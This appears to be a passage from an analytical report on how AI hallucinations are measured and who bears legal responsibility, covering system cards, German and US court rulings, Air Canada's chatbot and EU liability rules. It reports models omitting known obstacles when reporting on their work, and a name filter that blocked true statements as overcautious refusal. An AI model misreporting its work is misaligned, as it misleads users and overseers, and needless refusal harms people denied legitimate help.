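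The next major release reversed some of that improvement. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of OpenAI's card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that fails to mention a missing file or a failed login can leave its user with the same false impression as one that lies. The card has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI had a way to measure something of this kind, and it went ahead with the release.

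OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months earlier, partly over the model's honesty about its own work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the shelved model and still somewhat worse than GPT-6. Without comparable figures for all three, outsiders can't tell what standard OpenAI applied. The GPT-6 Astra card describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. But its hallucination section gives no error rate that would have stopped the release, despite OpenAI's 2025 promise to let hallucination block a launch.

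It is clearer how the behaviour guidelines could change products than how the error figures could, because OpenAI trains its models on the guidelines. The evidence on error figures mostly shows companies changing which numbers they publish. OpenAI did stop GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, but it would have had those results even if it had never published a system card.

Outsiders could use the change in OpenAI's cards between August and September to investigate this further. They could ask each new model the same medical, legal and financial questions and compare its progress on those with its progress on flagged conversations. If publication gives the company a reason to fix errors, errors on the subjects it no longer reports should fall more slowly.

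## Legal records: who is held responsible for false output

A developer that ignores its own error figures may still have to answer for a particular error in court. When a false answer harms someone, the user who believed it or the person it described may bear the loss. The law can also shift that loss to a business that offered the chatbot to its customers, or to the company that built the model.

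Court records are good evidence of who paid in a dispute, because both sides had to argue their case and a judge had to give reasons. But they don't reliably show how often false answers do harm, since a case exists only if somebody discovers the falsehood and thinks it worth the cost of a lawyer. This favours cases about reputation, because people who look up their own names can see at once that an answer is wrong, while a patient who follows bad medical advice may never find out.

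### Google's AI Overview in Munich

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam", according to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I, LG München I (2026). The Overview said that the shop was known for dubious business practices, and it linked the publisher to companies associated with subscription traps. The publisher submitted a sworn statement from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers that no such connection existed, and Google offered no real evidence against this. The Overview's first cited source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

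The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. Eight days after the first complaint, the Overview still contained similar claims.

On 28 May the court granted an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat eight statements about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers hadn't asked for damages, so the ruling costs Google little unless it repeats the claims. They lost on two points. They hadn't shown that they did not work with a certain debt collector, and one statement they objected to wasn't in either of the Overviews they had submitted.

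Google had relied on a 2018 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. The Federal Court reasoned that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to Overviews. They reasoned that links already make the internet usable, so an Overview is merely convenient, and that Google can check an Overview against the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

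The Overview had its own wording and structure. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the court gave most weight to the Overview's claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google weren't responsible for those claims, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made them.

Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

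The ruling may be narrower than it sounds, because the court suggested that Google's duty to check an Overview might begin only when somebody complains. The publishers had complained, so the court left the point open. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this point could matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. If the duty began only with a complaint, Google would have a strong reason to handle complaints well but a weaker one to prevent errors that nobody reports.

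Google announced that it would appeal the German ruling and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The ruling was not yet final on 12 June (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Deutsche Welle).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees other German courts that have dealt with similar questions converging on the view that a company answers for what its AI system states. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false Overview could be unlawful, but PPC Land reports that it dismissed the case because the Overview was not false.

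In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), decided four days after the Munich ruling, a perfume company objected to a search company's AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court treated the search company as providing only the technical means for a summary, and decided that it hadn't used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which was the question under trademark law. Grünecker's commentary contrasts this ruling with the Munich one, but the two are compatible because a company can be the author of a sentence without using it to advertise.

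### Walters v. OpenAI

In Georgia, OpenAI won a case about another false accusation. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. That was the right response, but after more requests it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

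The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, and *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) sets out its three separate reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up. Second, Walters failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

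To show fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The judge replied that under this rule OpenAI couldn't run a language model at all, "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done instead. According to the law firm Benesch, OpenAI's expert testified that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce such errors. Walters didn't challenge this testimony.

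The two outcomes don't show that Germany holds developers responsible and the United States doesn't, because the cases differed in many other ways.

| | Munich, 2026 | Georgia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible readers | Anyone who ran the search | One journalist, who doubted the claim |
| Warnings | None in the Overview, the court found | Several, which the journalist had seen |
| Request for correction | Made before the case | No retraction request as the law required |
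| What the claimant sought | An order to stop | Damages |
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Needed |

The courts also assumed different readers. The Munich judges pictured someone who glances at a front page. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the Georgia standard allows the reader "time for reflection". Few people who use a search engine stop to reflect on the answer. But a claim like Walters's could well fail elsewhere too. Tedone points out that English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

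An article from the AEI, an American think tank, argues that the Georgia outcome encourages developers to be open about their products' errors. But it may encourage only general notices like those chatbots already carry. The law professor Eric Goldman (2025) observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that this kind of lawsuit has no future if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim. Tedone doubts that they will always be enough. The more people trust AI, the harder it becomes to argue that a reasonable reader wouldn't take its statements as fact. Making a model more accurate may therefore weaken its developer's defence for the errors that remain.

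The court's approach to fault gives developers a better incentive, because OpenAI benefited from having worked to reduce hallucinations. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside submission that proposed a more specific test, based on whether the claimant had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false output. Walters could plausibly have identified one. ChatGPT had already replied that it couldn't open the link, so his lawyers could have tried to show that OpenAI knew how to make it keep declining.

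### Suits against Google and Meta

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims to have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River seeks more than $100 million and says customers cancelled contracts after reading such claims. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have shown that readers believed a false statement and acted on it.

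The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Bias is a different problem from invented facts, so the agreement doesn't necessarily make Meta's chatbot less likely to defame other people. In October Starbuck sued Google for $15 million over false accusations that included sexual assault. Google responded that hallucination is a well-known problem with all language models.

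By the end of 2025, neither suit against Google had produced a judgment. The Meta settlement sets no precedent, and the two sides didn't disclose whether Meta paid anything.

### When the business or professional pays

Companies that put a chatbot on their own websites have found it harder to avoid responsibility. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The answer linked to a page explaining Air Canada's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip.

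Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Bahr, the tribunal also considered that Moffatt had looked into his options and then pursued the refund the chatbot described, which supported his claim that he had relied on its answer. Riehl, by contrast, had doubted ChatGPT's summary and checked it.

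The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) recounts that a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports. It ordered the clinic to stop and to pay €260 plus interest to the consumer association that had sued, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may yet rule on when a business is responsible for its chatbot's output.

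In both cases, the customer or consumer group could sue the business it was dealing with and didn't have to find out who had built the software. This makes claims easier, but it means a developer loses money only if its business customers demand compensation or switch to a more reliable model. The sums here are too small to make either likely.

Professionals are also held responsible for errors they pass on. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Courts have punished lawyers rather than developers because lawyers are responsible for what they file. Such cases have since become common in American courts, and one tracker had recorded 1,598 by June 2026.

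That count is not an error rate. Opposing lawyers and judges look up citations as part of their work, so they catch invented cases far more reliably than most users catch errors. The count can also rise while models improve, because more people use them for legal work and courts have learned to check. When Queen and Zou repeated the older tests, some newer models rarely produced fake references.

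A client can sometimes recover part of the cost. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. An academic had found that its report on the welfare system cited nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in the AEI article, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Deloitte was paid for expertise and could reasonably have been expected to check its references. A member of the public with a medical question is less able to meet that obligation.

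### Rules that could move costs to developers

European data protection law already gives individuals a claim against developers. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. That would have made ChatGPT useless for questions about him. Unlike a database, a model that guesses has no single entry to correct.

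A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his sons. The invented story included true details, such as his home town. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer repeated the story once it could search the web, but argued that the false data might remain in the model. These are a campaign group's allegations, not findings by a regulator. The regulation also covers only data about living people. The Munich court couldn't apply it because the publishers were companies, and the regulation doesn't help someone misled about a drug.

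The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could help someone injured by false output. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. Developers can't exclude this liability in their terms of service.

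The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't have helped the Munich publishers, Moffatt or Deloitte's client.

Even a physical injury may not be enough for liability if the product's only fault was a false statement. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper that had printed a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

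A developer could compare its chatbot's advice to the newspaper's tip. An injured user could reply that the software itself was defective because it generated a dangerous answer. Judges will have to decide between these views, and the Munich reasoning could help either side, because treating an AI answer as the company's own statement makes the company look more responsible for it but also more like a newspaper. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make fault-based claims easier.

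American senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. Lummis's approach makes sense if the professional can spot the error, but the patient or client would still bear the loss if nobody did.

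### Whether liability has changed any product

The Munich Overview changed before the judgment. Searches no longer produced the disputed text, and a newer version warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text. The specific warning suggests that the complaint may have had some effect, but Google generates Overviews afresh and they often vary, so the text might have changed without it. The change also concerned only one publisher.

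In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In December 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write his name. It did the same with the names of several other people, some of whom had complained about false statements. OpenAI's filter prevented further falsehoods about Hood, but it also blocked true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood.

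Other companies have withdrawn products. Air Canada's chatbot seemed to be gone from its website by the time the press reported on Moffatt's case. In November 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had produced a false sexual assault allegation against her. She hadn't sued, so political pressure and bad publicity may have mattered more than legal risk. None of these companies is known to have trained a model to guess less because of a lawsuit.

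### Excessive refusals and the advantage of size

Critics of developer liability fear that it would lead to more filters like the one for Hood's name. Grünecker warns in a commentary that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Economic theory supports this concern, since a developer that pays too much for errors will withhold answers that users would have wanted. For example, a journalist investigating a real fraud would get less help if chatbots stopped discussing accusations against companies.

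Google similarly argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court replied that Google had neither explained this in detail nor supported it with evidence. The injunction prohibits only specified false statements, so Google can comply by removing or correcting them. A better option than blocking a name is for the developer to check a damaging claim against the linked pages before showing it, and leave out only that claim if the pages don't support it.

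How much liability increases refusals therefore depends on the rule. Strict liability for every error would push developers to answer less often, while a duty to check after a complaint would affect far fewer answers. Researchers could measure the effect in Germany by comparing how often Overviews appear on searches that combine a company's name with "scam" before and after May 2026, with neighbouring countries as a control.

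Liability could also favour large companies. Goldman points out that courts may judge negligence by industry standards, which a market leader like OpenAI largely sets for itself and smaller developers may struggle to meet. OpenAI also had at least six lawyers from three firms for a case in which the claimant conceded that he had lost nothing, while a start-up might have had to settle.

Protecting developers can still hurt small businesses by leaving the cost of errors with a clinic or a solo lawyer who can't retrain the model and may not be able to negotiate its terms of use. A duty to respond to complaints would also burden small developers less than a duty to prevent every error, because a company with fewer users will usually receive fewer complaints.
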